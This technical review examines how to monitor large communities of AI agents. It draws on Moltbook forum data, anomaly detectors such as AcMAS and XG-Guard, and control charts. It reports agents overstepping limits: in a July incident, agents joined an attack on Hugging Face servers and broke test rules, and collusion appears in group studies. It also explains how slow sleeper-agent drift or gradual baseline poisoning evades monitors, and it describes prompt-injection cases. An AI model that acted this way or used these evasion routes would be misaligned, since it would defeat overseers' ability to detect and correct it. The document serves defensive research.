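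Agents also moved further from their descriptions over time. Among those active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Feng and colleagues then took 9,214 agents and compared the posts each had written before and after its most upvoted post. For 71 per cent of them, the later posts were less similar to the persona. The average fell from 0.345 to 0.256. (Both values are below the 0.491 that was typical of random pairs, so the two tests may not use the same scale.)

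Feng and colleagues interpret the second result as an effect of social reward, but there are other explanations. If similarity falls over time anyway, dividing an agent's posts at almost any point will show a drop. New agents often introduce themselves, and an introduction naturally resembles a profile. Many agents also took up "minting", which meant creating tokens by posting a fixed snippet of code. Minting posts make up 57 per cent of the dataset and 96 per cent of everything posted on 9 February. The drift test's selection criteria do not exclude these posts, so an agent that introduced itself, collected some upvotes and then began minting would count as having drifted.

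Whatever its cause, drift is too common to identify misaligned agents. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 9,214 agents (92) were misaligned and that all of them had drifted. A monitor that flagged drift would catch all 92, but it would flag 6,538 agents in total, giving it a precision of 1.4 per cent.

A profile is also a poor guide to what the operator wants, because the operator's instructions are private. An agent whose profile says "helpful assistant" may have been told to promote a token. If an agent has a job, such as reviewing code, a monitor could compare its actions with the written assignment. A departure from the assignment would be more informative than a departure from a one-line biography.

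### More posts after upvotes

Feng and colleagues also conclude that upvotes lead agents to post more. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60 per cent among agents with the highest karma (a running total of the approval an agent has received) and fell steadily with karma, to about 35 per cent among agents with a karma of 5.

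This is weak evidence of a change in pace. An agent that posts once a day for ten days, and whose most popular post is on the fourth day, will have made 60 per cent of its posts after that one without speeding up. Early posts may also have had an advantage. Price and colleagues found that the first quarter of agents to arrive received an average of 1,692 upvotes each and the last quarter fewer than 2, although the early arrivals had longer to collect them. If agents' most popular posts tend to be early ones, most of their other posts will come afterwards.

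To show that upvotes affect how often agents post, researchers would need to compare agents' posts per day before and after they receive upvotes, ideally alongside similar agents that received none. Until someone does this, a monitor should not dismiss a sudden rise in posting just because the agent has recently become popular.

### Hostile and harmful posts

Open hostility is fairly rare on Moltbook, but hostile posts and comments tend to appear together. Feng and colleagues used a language model to identify posts and comments that attacked another agent. They found that 3.6 per cent of comments under non-hostile posts were hostile, compared with 13.7 per cent under hostile posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9 per cent of the replies were too, compared with 11.1 per cent otherwise. Agents may have been reacting to the earlier hostility or to the subject under discussion. Most hostile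 comments received no reply, and the replies to the rest were mostly neutral.

A monitor should therefore compare a hostile comment with others in the same thread, because the forum-wide rate would make it look rarer than it is. Even under a hostile post, however, about six in seven comments are not hostile, so a hostile comment is still a somewhat useful signal.

Harmful content in a broader sense is much more common. Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts that two human experts had labelled for topic and harmfulness. They then labelled about 2.5 million posts and comments automatically, matching each to the group of expert-labelled posts it most resembled. This put 3.1 per cent in the "toxic" category, which covers insults and harassment. Another 17.3 per cent were "manipulative" and 7.2 per cent were "malicious", which includes scams and leaks of private data, bringing the total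 to 27.6 per cent. That total is a rough estimate, because they give no error rate for the automatic step in their description of the method. The "manipulative" category is also broad, ranging from excessive flattery to hostility towards humans.

If the estimate is even roughly right, Moltbook fails a basic requirement for a baseline. Among posts and comments about economics, 48 per cent were malicious, so a detector trained on them would treat scams as normal. The operator could remove the harmful material first, but that would require examples of misconduct, which anomaly detection is meant to do without.

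Harm is also concentrated, with ten of the 30,528 authors in this part of the data producing a fifth of all harmful items. The most prolific of the ten wrote 22,447 harmful items, mainly because it wrote so much. These made up 35 per cent of its output, not far above the average author's 29 per cent. Another wrote fewer than 7,500, but they made up 99 per cent of its output. A moderator with little time would do well to start with the busiest accounts, but a high count alone does not show that an unusually large share of an account's output is harmful. It also does not show that the agent is misaligned, since its operator may want it to post scams.

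Votes do not help separate good agents from bad ones. Across 6.7 million comments there were only 1,084 downvotes. The ten accounts responsible for the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents sometimes object to others' posts in words but almost never downvote them. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the general neglect of voting to the platform's instructions, which for most of the period did not tell agents to vote. An absence of downvotes therefore can't be read as approval.

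### Instructions that change overnight

Moltbook influences its agents directly. Their software fetches a checklist from the platform at regular intervals (every 30 minutes from early February), and the agents work through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the platform's instruction files to date six changes, and compared activity before and after each one.

On 8 February, Moltbook limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours. New agents' first-day actions fell from an average of 33 to 4. Comments were collapsing across the whole platform in the same week, so the limits may not account for all of the drop. Around 1 March, a new checklist for agents included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. Posts per day fell by 48 per cent, though the study had only four days of data after the change.

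A monitor that compared each agent with its own past would have raised many false alarms on these dates. If it had compared agents with each other on the same day, most of the effect would have cancelled out, but it could not have detected a harmful change that affected every agent at once. An operator can reduce the problem by logging every change to the agents' instructions, so that a monitor can check whether a shift in behaviour follows one. Outside observers of Moltbook had to reconstruct that log from web archives.

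### Whose behaviour do the data record?

It is unclear how much of this is the agents' own behaviour. Price and colleagues say that public records cannot show whether a human, an agent or a simple script runs an account. Li and colleagues treated all activity as coming from autonomous agents, which they acknowledge may overstate the agents' autonomy. In a separate study cited by Feng and colleagues, Ning Li used the timing of activity to distinguish human influence from autonomous behaviour, and concluded that humans had started many of the viral episodes on Moltbook. The forum's most striking behaviour may therefore be less useful than the rest for setting a baseline.

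The number of accounts also exaggerates the number of independent participants. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every X account linked to the agents had only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The two findings cover different sets of agents, since most registered agents never posted. But one X account per agent does not mean one person per agent. Nearly all the X accounts still had the default picture, and their median number of followers was zero, as one might expect if people had opened them only to register agents.

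Six of the ten most harmful authors each produced between 13,000 and 16,500 harmful items, making up 63 to 66 per cent of each author's output. This pattern is consistent with a single operator running the same agent under six names, although the study does not establish that. If so, a monitor that counted the six separately would overestimate how common such behaviour is.

There is little information about which models the agents run on. Only 1.5 per cent name one in their profiles, and 89 per cent of those name Claude. These agents may not be typical, and their profiles may be wrong. If most agents on the forum run on a handful of models, behaviour that looks normal for agents in general may be specific to those models. A harmless agent on a different model could then stand out, and an update to a popular model could change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once.

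The most serious limitation for monitoring is that Moltbook is a forum without assigned tasks. The agents in the 2026 incidents had tasks and limits, and their misconduct consisted largely of breaking those limits. An observer of Moltbook has no such limits to check posts against. Data from the forum can suggest how unequal activity might be in a large open community, but not how often a well-behaved coding agent retries after a refusal or how many messages it normally sends to the agents it works with. An operator has to collect that baseline from its own agents at work.

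### Moltbook after the launch

All these researchers except De Marzo, Marin and Garcia studied only the forum's first six weeks or less, and it has since become much quieter. The number of agents active in a week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. By early October, agents were adding roughly 10,000 posts a day, and only a few dozen new agents a day were starting to post or comment. A baseline from February would make almost any day in October look abnormally quiet.

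Some patterns have been more stable than the totals. De Marzo and his co-authors compared posts from the 15th of each month from February to August and found that interest faded similarly each month. The percentage growth rate of a post's comments was roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, so it was about ten times lower after ten hours than after one. Most posts went quiet within hours, but a few stayed active for days. A monitor could use this curve to notice when an old thread suddenly becomes active again, but it would have to read the thread to find out why. Renewed activity might mean that agents have begun to use the thread as a meeting place.

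## How do anomaly detectors single out an agent, and how well do they do it?

An operator that has a baseline still needs a way to measure how far each agent departs from it. Most of the detectors that researchers have built for groups of agents work in four steps:

1. Turn the agent's behaviour into numbers. A detector usually converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
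2. Describe the normal range. The simplest description is the average of the lists from agents that behaved well.
3. Score each agent by its distance from that average.
4. Choose a threshold, and flag every agent that scores above it.

Detectors differ mainly in the data they use and in what they treat as normal.

### Permitted contacts

Graph methods use the interaction graph as well as the text of the messages. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws a graph whose points include agents and tools, such as a program that sends email, and whose lines are messages and tool calls. Before the agents start work, the monitor maps the contacts that the system's configuration allows. A language model then drafts a list of normal and suspicious behaviour for each role, and a security expert corrects it.

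Once the agents are running, SentinelAgent adds each message and tool call to the graph. It checks whether any agent has acted outside its role and whether any message contains planted instructions. It also compares whole paths through the graph with a library of known attack routes, since steps that look harmless individually can do damage together. If a path looks suspicious, SentinelAgent rechecks each step with a stricter setting. If it still finds nothing wrong with any single step, it refers the case to a person.

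This method compares an agent's behaviour with written expectations instead of an average. Fixed rules decide what is permitted, and language models judge the content, so the results depend on how reliable those models are. The expectations also can't be too narrow. The researchers point out that treating every unpredicted path as an attack would produce many false alarms.

They demonstrated the system on two small groups of agents. The first was an email assistant made up of three agents that sorted incoming mail, summarised important messages and wrote replies. In one attack, an email disguised as a routine notice contained a request to forward it to someone else, and the assistant did so. The email took the same route through the graph as any message that deserved an automatic reply, so the monitor had to rely on the email's content and the address the assistant sent it to. The second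 group was Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. The attack on it used a text file containing the claim that its contents could be seen only by running it as a program. When run, it uploaded a private file to an outside server.

SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems, but He and colleagues built these cases themselves and report no detection rate or false alarm rate, so the demonstrations don't show how often the method works.

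A map of permitted contacts would have suited OpenAI's hacking tests in July. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, so the map would have had no links between them, and any message from one agent to another would have broken the rules, however ordinary its wording. The monitor would still have needed to record what agents wrote to the package store, which a designer could easily have overlooked by thinking of the store only as a source of software.

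### The theme of a conversation

Writing down every role takes work, and an agent can do harm while staying within its role. XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), instead compares each agent with the others in the same conversation. It averages what all the agents have written, treats the result as the theme of the conversation, and gives high anomaly scores to agents whose messages are far from that theme.

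XG-Guard starts by making an embedding of each agent's whole message and one of each token, which is a word or part of a word. It then passes these through a graph neural network, a program that adjusts each agent's numbers according to those of the agents connected to it. Too much of this mixing would make a compromised agent look like its neighbours, so the detector adds the agent's original numbers back in. If h₁ to h_N are the resulting lists for the messages of N agents, then:

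theme = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

message score of agent i = distance between h_i and the theme

XG-Guard calculates a token score in a similar way, by averaging the distances of all the tokens in the message from a theme of their own. This helps when only a few words are harmful, such as a request for private data in the middle of a sensible answer. It puts the two scores on a common scale and combines them:

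combined score = message score + c × token score

Here c is the covariance of the two scores, which measures whether they rise and fall together. If the agents with high message scores also have high token scores, c is positive and the token scores add to the result. If the two scores rank the agents in opposite orders, c is negative and the detector reverses the effect of the token scores.

With this weighting, the full detector had an AUROC of about 0.99 in a test where compromised agents misused tools. Using messages alone gave 0.91, and a plain average of the two scores gave about 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

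The researchers trained XG-Guard only on conversations in which nobody had attacked the agents. It learned to give agents low scores when it compared them with the theme of their own conversation, and high scores when the theme came from another conversation chosen at random. These mismatches stand in for misconduct. The detector therefore learns to recognise off-topic agents, which is useful only to the extent that misbehaving agents go off topic.

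Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard mainly on agents running GPT-4o-mini. The agents answered questions on common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, or used tools. Compromised agents had harmful instructions, false memories or tools that served an attacker. The researchers also varied which agents could communicate with each other, connecting them in a chain, a tree, a star or at random.

Across the 24 combinations of test and arrangement, AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.996. The researchers write that it exceeded 0.90 everywhere, but two of their results are slightly lower. The detector from *BlindGuard* (2025), which also learns without examples of attacks, scored between 0.56 and 0.94. G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled attacks, scored highest, between 0.95 and 1. Examples of misconduct help when an operator has them, but a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss another.

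An older general-purpose method, DOMINANT, scored only 0.27 to 0.33 on one of the false-memory tests. It usually rated uncompromised agents as more suspicious than compromised ones. A detector that works on other kinds of graph may therefore point to the wrong agents here.

These tests give no false alarm rate, because XG-Guard always flags the three agents with the highest scores, even if no agent in the team is misbehaving. The paper doesn't give the team size, but in an innocent team of ten the false alarm rate would be 30 per cent.

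XG-Guard shows which words raised an agent's score, which makes a flag easier for a person to check. In the published examples, these include "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", along with some meaningless punctuation. The phrases suggest that some of the compromised agents were fairly easy to recognise from their wording.

The theme is a good standard only while most agents in the conversation are behaving well. On OpenAI's improvised board, most agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A detector that took its theme from the board's messages might well have given its highest anomaly scores to the agents that didn't join.

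### The average activation

Harmful messages can read like ordinary ones, so some researchers examine the model's activations instead. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, a detector that records activations from the model's final layer as the agent finishes each reply. These activations reflect everything the agent has read and written up to that point.

AcMAS first scales each list of activations to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters. If u₁ to u_n are the scaled lists from n normal runs and u is the list from the agent under examination, then:

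m = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_n) / n

score = 1 − u · m

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The closer an agent's activations are to the direction of the average, the lower its score.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two normal runs gave (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), so m is (0.9, 0.3). An agent with activations of (0.96, 0.28) scores 1 − (0.864 + 0.084), or about 0.05. An agent with (0.6, 0.8) scores 1 − (0.54 + 0.24), or 0.22. AcMAS's usual threshold is 0.12, so it would flag only the second agent.

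In the main tests, the agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and up to 40 per cent of them were compromised. Attackers had inserted misleading text into these agents' questions, falsified their tool results or planted false memories. AcMAS detected between 92 and 95 per cent of the compromised agents, with a false alarm rate of 4 to 7 per cent and an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. In another test with four different models and groups of 8 to 80 agents, it classified over 97 per cent of cases correctly.

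Xu and colleagues also compared agents that take turns in fixed rounds with agents that each work at their own pace, as they would on a forum. Letting agents work at their own pace made little difference to AcMAS, which examines each agent separately, but the graph methods did much worse. On common-sense questions, G-Safeguard's detection rate fell from 82 to 55 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from 20 to 45 per cent. *BlindGuard*'s method did worse than chance, flagging 42 per cent of compromised agents and 52 per cent of uncompromised ones. Both methods' results varied widely from run to run.

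AcMAS can calculate a useful average from only about 50 normal runs, and its check adds roughly 0.2 per cent to the model's response time. The main practical limit is that an operator renting a closed model over the internet doesn't receive its activations. A company such as OpenAI, which runs its own models, could use the method.

The detector did very badly when the task changed. Using an average calculated from 100 normal runs on common-sense questions, it flagged every innocent agent when the agents were using tools instead. Adding 100 normal runs of the new task made no difference, but adding 200 reduced the false alarm rate to 16 per cent, and adding 300 reduced it to 7 per cent. The false alarm rate also started at 100 per cent when the task changed from common-sense questions to one of the false-memory tests, but it fell to 19 per cent after 100 new runs.

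These were severe tests, because the researchers picked the tasks whose averages were furthest from that of the common-sense questions. The researchers suggest discarding the old average when the task changes and calculating a new one from 50 to 100 runs. That is reasonable if the operator assigns the tasks, but where agents choose their own work, a harmless agent that takes on a new kind of job could look exactly like a compromised one.

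AcMAS may also partly be detecting differences in the agents' instructions. In the sample instructions for the false-memory tests, ordinary agents are told to work out the answer by discussing the question with others, while compromised agents are told to answer from the text supplied to them, then talk to the others and "convince them of your answer". An agent's activations reflect everything it has read, including its instructions. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to include innocent agents whose instructions differ just as much from those of the ordinary agents.

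When agents work in rounds, AcMAS also updates its average after each round. The new average is 70 per cent of the old one plus 30 per cent of the average for agents it did not flag. This lets the baseline change with the conversation, but a compromised agent that escapes detection also contributes to it. An attacker might exploit this by changing an agent's behaviour gradually. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and leave it to future work.

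### Agents that hide their intent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, tried to detect agents whose instructions told them to harm a team's work while appearing cooperative. Their detector, AgentXposed, compares an agent with its own past. It borrows a model of human personality called HEXACO, which has six traits, including honesty-humility and conscientiousness. A language model reads the agent's role and early messages and rates each trait from 1 to 10, then rates them again as the conversation continues:

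drift = average change across the six traits, ignoring whether each went up or down

If an agent's ratings change by 2, 0, 1, 3, 0 and 1 points, its drift is 7/6, or about 1.2. This is above the threshold of 1, so AgentXposed starts questioning the agent with a method adapted from police interrogations. It updates the ratings after each answer and bases its verdict on the size of the drift. This can work even if the agent has no personality, because the ratings are another way of turning text into numbers.

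The researchers tested AgentXposed on logs of small GPT-4o-mini teams answering multiple-choice questions, with one harmful agent in each team. It caught 56 to 78 per cent of these agents, with a precision of 75 to 84 per cent. It was best at finding agents that argued for inferior answers and worst at finding those that only slowed the discussion down. Two other personality models, the Big Five and Myers-Briggs, gave poorer results overall.

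In teams with a coordinator, the detector caught up to 95 per cent of agents that misbehaved openly, for example by confidently stating invented facts, but only 60 to 75 per cent of those that hid their intent.

Xie and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate, but it can be roughly estimated from their percentages, which are consistent with a test of 80 harmful agents of each kind. In the best result, the detector would have flagged 62 of the 80 harmful agents and 12 innocent ones. In the other tests, it would have flagged up to 16 innocent agents. If each team had between two and four innocent members, the false alarm rate was between 4 and 10 per cent.

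It is slightly surprising that the method works at all in these tests, because the agents had harmful instructions from the start. The harmful behaviour may have become more obvious as the discussion went on, or the questions may have brought it out. The main results combine observation and questioning, so they don't show how much each contributed.

### Setting the threshold

Xu and colleagues chose their threshold by trying many values on runs that they had already labelled as normal or compromised. They kept the value with the highest F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate:

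F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is close to 1 only if precision and recall are both high. The best threshold was between 0.10 and 0.14 in all five main tests, so 0.12 was chosen. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 increased the false alarm rate to 12 per cent, and raising it to 0.16 caused the detector to miss 15 per cent of compromised agents.

AcMAS learns what is normal without examples of attacks, but its threshold depends on them. An operator worried about a new kind of misconduct would have no such examples, and so could not be sure that a threshold of 0.12 was still sensible.

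The best threshold also depends on what share of the tested agents are compromised, because F1 includes precision. A threshold that works well when 40 per cent of agents are compromised will usually be too low when only a few in a thousand are. Maximising F1 can give a different threshold from maximising the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which doesn't depend on that share, although the researchers treat the two as equivalent.

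An operator could instead set the threshold using innocent runs alone. For a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would choose the score that only one innocent run in a thousand exceeds. Estimating that score requires far more data than calculating an average. Fifty runs are too few, and an operator would need about 3,000 innocent runs with no false alarms to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.1 per cent. Even then, the operator would not know how many misbehaving agents the detector would catch.

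### When misbehaviour is rare

In a large community with few misaligned agents, a detector with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent can flag far more innocent agents than misaligned ones. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 agents are misaligned, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of them, or 18. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,980 innocent agents, or 499. Only 18 of the 517 flagged agents are misaligned, a precision of about 3.5 per cent.

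| False alarm rate | Misaligned agents flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. A detector that caught all 20 misaligned agents would still have a precision of less than 4 per cent if it also flagged 5 per cent of the innocent ones. The detector in this example would need a false alarm rate of about 0.18 per cent, far below any rate in these studies, for half of its flags to be correct.

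AcMAS's best results show how much the base rate matters. On common-sense questions, it had a detection rate of 95 per cent, a false alarm rate of 4 per cent and a precision of 96 per cent. These figures are consistent only if roughly half the agents were compromised, somewhat more than the 40 per cent maximum that Xu and colleagues describe. In the community of 10,000, the same detector would correctly flag 19 agents and wrongly flag 399, giving a precision of 4.5 per cent.

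Accuracy, the share of all agents that a detector classifies correctly, is even less informative, because a monitor that never flagged an agent would still classify 99.8 per cent of this community correctly.

A high AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is. At 0.995, near the best result for both XG-Guard and AcMAS, an innocent agent scores higher than a misaligned one in only 0.5 per cent of comparisons. But with 9,980 innocent agents, about 50 would score higher than a typical misaligned agent. At 0.87, XG-Guard's lowest result, about 1,300 would.

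Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. AcMAS examines every reply, and an agent on a long task may write hundreds. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an innocent agent would have a 64 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in 20 replies. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on agents doing unusual tasks.

A detector with low precision can still be useful for deciding where to look. In the example, an operator could read 517 transcripts instead of 10,000 and still find 18 of the 20 misaligned agents. A second check with the same detection and false alarm rates would leave about 16 misaligned agents and 25 innocent ones, raising precision to 39 per cent. This figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both may flag an agent whose task is strange but legitimate. The operator should not disconnect every agent that the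 first check flags, since nearly all of them would be innocent.

### From planted agents to misaligned ones

In each of these studies, the researchers who built the detector also ran the tests.

| Detector | Standard of comparison | Agents in the tests | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelAgent (He and colleagues) | Written roles and permitted contacts | Two small systems | Detected the demonstrated attacks; no rate | Not reported |
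| XG-Guard (Pan and colleagues) | Theme of the current conversation | Team size not stated | AUROC of 0.87 to 0.996 | Always flags three agents |
| AcMAS (Xu and colleagues) | Average activation in normal runs | Up to 80 | 92 to 95% | 4 to 7% |
| AgentXposed (Xie and colleagues) | The agent's own earlier behaviour | Small teams | 56 to 78% | Roughly 4 to 10%, estimated from other figures |

The misbehaving agents in these tests had all received harmful input, such as an instruction, a false memory or a falsified tool result. Most worked in small teams and answered short questions. The results are therefore evidence about compromised agents, and there are several reasons to doubt that they carry over to misaligned ones.

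A misaligned agent may have read only what innocent agents have also read. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the agents that broke the rules had the same kind of task and the same rules as those that did not. If a detector mainly picks up planted text, it would have had nothing to find in these tests until the agents began reading one another's messages. Deciding to break a rule may itself change an agent's activations in a recognisable way, but the AcMAS tests do not cover this.

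The baseline may contain the fault the detector is meant to catch. AcMAS calculates its average from normal runs of the model it monitors. If that model tends to cheat when a task seems impossible, some of the runs an operator regards as normal may include cheating, and the detector will treat cheating as ordinary. This is a realistic concern because nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one research model.

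Long runs are also harder to judge. An agent that works for days may move between reading documentation, writing code and repairing its own mistakes, and each switch could count as a change of task. AcMAS flagged every innocent agent after a large change of this kind. A separate baseline for each activity might help, but the operator would need a reliable way to tell which activity an agent was doing.

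However, some misaligned agents may be easier to catch than the ones in these tests. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about breaking the rules and showed little interest in hiding from humans. AgentXposed was much better at finding agents that made no effort to hide, and messages about another company's servers have little to do with the theme of an ordinary hacking exercise. Catching such agents would be weak evidence that a detector could catch ones that conceal their aims.

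The records of the July incident could be a more realistic test. OpenAI has transcripts from agents that joined the attack, and most of the agents it launched on the same tasks never took part in the board's discussions. Researchers could check whether a detector separates the two groups before the attack begins. They would have to exclude messages copied from the board, or the detector might only learn to recognise which agents had read it.

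Such a test would also need a baseline from outside the board, because misconduct had become normal there.

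## How can a monitor notice that a whole community has changed?

Comparing agents with one another finds nothing when they have all changed together, and examining them one at a time can miss harm they do jointly. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers and allows each of its 50 agents to look up 20 customer records a day. Together, the agents can collect the entire customer list in one day without any of them exceeding its limit.

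An agent is corrigible if people can correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites research by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who showed that a group can lack this safety property even when every member has it. Huang and colleagues found that conformity and behaviour resembling collusion arose frequently in repeated trials, without any instruction to the agents to act that way. In *Multi-Agent AI Control*, Makins, Angelini and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that monitors of single agents become less likely to catch even one attacker as more agents act together.

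Anderson also warns of "sudden turns", in which many agents start to misbehave at about the same time. An idea may spread from agent to agent through messages. Or the agents may all react the same way to something in their surroundings, such as a passage in a shared code library, in which case there may be no messages between them for a monitor to find. His main example is the Hugging Face attack, but those agents were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is weak evidence of how often agents doing ordinary work would turn together.

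### The group's path on a control chart

Factories use control charts to check whether a process is running as usual. The chart shows one measurement over time, with an upper and a lower limit, and a point outside the limits raises an alarm. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted the idea to groups of agents. To do so, they had to reduce the behaviour of a whole group to a single number:

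1. Put the same questions to every agent at regular intervals, and turn each answer into an embedding.
2. Measure how far apart the agents' answers are. This includes comparing each agent with its own answers at other times.
3. Use these distances to place the agents in a common space, much as one could draw a map from a table of distances between towns. An agent whose answers change moves across the map.
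4. Compare the positions of the whole group at different times. Give each time a number, so that times at which the group looked similar have similar numbers. These numbers trace the group's path.
5. Calculate the usual range of the number, and raise an alarm when it leaves that range.

With M questions, the distance in step 2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of embeddings, divided by M. For step 5, let m be the average of the group's number over some earlier period and s its standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies:

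lower limit = m − k × s

upper limit = m + k × s

The operator chooses k. If the number follows a bell curve and nothing has changed, a k of 3 gives a false alarm in about 0.27 per cent of checks.

The choice of earlier period matters more. A fixed chart always uses the same period, usually the beginning of the run. An adaptive chart uses the most recent values, so its limits move as the group changes.

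Helm and his co-authors compared a fixed chart with an adaptive one in a simulation of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents answered questions from memory and learned by asking each other. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, like the answer to "What is the weather today?" Agents that updated their memories therefore had good reason to keep changing. The fixed chart, based on steps 100 to 300, raised repeated false alarms as the group changed, while the adaptive chart, based on the latest 200 steps, stayed mostly within its limits.

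### Changes too slow for the chart

The researchers then made one of the five a sleeper agent, which behaved normally until step 400. After that, it replaced a growing share of its answers, up to 75 per cent, with a set phrase. Other agents stored the phrase and passed it on.

The adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row when the sleeper took 10 steps to reach its full rate. When the sleeper took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved along with the group, and the path stayed largely inside them. The slow attack also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast attack but partly recovered, whereas the slow attack gradually reduced it to a lower level.

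The chart missed the slow attack because it compares each new value only with recent ones. Suppose that the group's number averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the limits are 1.7 and 2.3 when k is 3. A jump to 2.5 raises an alarm at once. But if the number rises by 0.001 at each step, it stays only about 0.1 above the average of the previous 200 steps, well inside the limits. After 1,000 steps, it has risen by 1.0, or ten times its standard deviation, without raising an alarm.

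Even a sudden change is visible on the chart only for a while. Once the latest 200 steps all come after the change, the new behaviour counts as normal, so an operator who dismisses the first alarms may get no more.

Helm and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough set of sleeper agents can move the group by any amount up to a limit while barely raising the alarm rate. In their model, the eventual effect depends on the total number of false answers, but the chance of an alarm depends on how many fall within one window, so spreading the same number over a longer time keeps the effect and makes an alarm less likely. The proof assumes that the group's number varies around a constant average when nothing is wrong, which they acknowledge was not true even in their own simulation.

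They suspect that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack, but they have not proved this. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent data. Using it alongside the adaptive chart might still help, because one could catch an attack slow enough to evade the other.

The dilemma is less severe if the operator knows that some answers should never change. Without an attack, the simulated agents answered the 40 permanent questions almost perfectly. A fixed chart covering only those questions would probably have caught the slow attack without reacting to the changing answers, although an attacker could evade it by lying only about the other ten. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend measuring agents against a reference inside the organisation that stays the same when the agents' surroundings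 change. A text search would also have found the set phrase easily, since honest agents rarely give the same answer to unrelated questions.

In a larger simulation, Helm and colleagues used up to 100,000 agents, with a simple program in place of the language model. In one test, 100 sleeper agents joined a community of 100,000 in which each agent had about 1,000 contacts. By the end, 57 per cent of the honest agents had the phrase in memory, compared with 8 per cent when there were only 10 sleepers. With 100 sleepers, alarms were about a third less frequent than in runs without sleepers. When there were 50 questions instead of 500, a single sleeper reached every honest agent at every community size tested. In communities of 1,000 or more, alarms were then 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent as usual.

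These results probably exaggerate how easily false answers would spread. The simple program copied the behaviour of GPT-4o-mini agents, which had instructions to return whatever answer was in their memory. An agent that can check a claim or question its source might not pass it on.

The method has several practical limits. An operator can question its own agents, but an outsider can only read what agents post on a forum such as Moltbook. An alarm does not identify the agent responsible. The map in these tests used data from the whole run, but a live monitor would have to base its map on an initial period, and any agent already misbehaving then would affect it. The chart tracks only agents' answers, and an agent can answer every question correctly while attacking another company's servers.

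### Agents that do the same rare thing

A monitor can build a co-action network from records of what agents did, without asking them anything. Researchers developed the method to find social media accounts that secretly work together. They link accounts that do the same unusual thing at nearly the same time, then look for dense clusters, in which most members are linked to one another.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes a general procedure for finding coordinated accounts. The investigator first guesses what such accounts would have in common, such as the links or images they share. The investigator then records which accounts shared which items and connects accounts according to how much their items overlap. Popular items must count for less, because many unconnected people will mention the same celebrity.

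The act should therefore be rare. *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023), for example, connected accounts whose posts contained at least five of the same hashtags in the same order. The investigator also has to decide what counts as "nearly the same time" and how often two accounts must coincide. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) describes a method for Facebook links that uses exactly these two settings.

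An invented community of 100 agents includes A, B, C, D and E. The monitor gives each action a weight of ln(100/n), where ln is the natural logarithm and n is the number of agents that performed the action. An action that every agent performs has a weight of zero, and rarer actions have higher weights. Two agents share an action only if they perform it within a minute of each other.

| Action | Agents that did it | Weight | Which of the five did it within the same minute? |
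|---|---:|---:|---|
| Open the general instructions | 100 | 0 | A, B, C, D and E |
| Install a popular package | 50 | 0.7 | A and D |
| Contact an obscure web address | 4 | 3.2 | A, B and C; E did so six hours later |
| Create a file called "lantern-7" | 5 | 3.0 | A, B and C; D and E did so later, at different times |

The monitor adds up the weights of the actions each pair of agents shares, and draws a line between them if the total is at least 5. A, B and C share both rare actions, so each pair among them has a total of 6.2, and the three form a fully connected cluster. A and D have a total of only 0.7, so they are not linked. One shared action is never enough for a line here, because even an action that only two agents perform has a weight of 3.9.

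The threshold of 5 is arbitrary. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) offers a more principled test, which shuffles the links between accounts and items to find how much similarity would arise by chance. In the example, the chance that two particular agents would both perform both rare actions is about 1 in 400,000, even ignoring the timing. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so the chance of finding at least one such pair is about 1 in 80.

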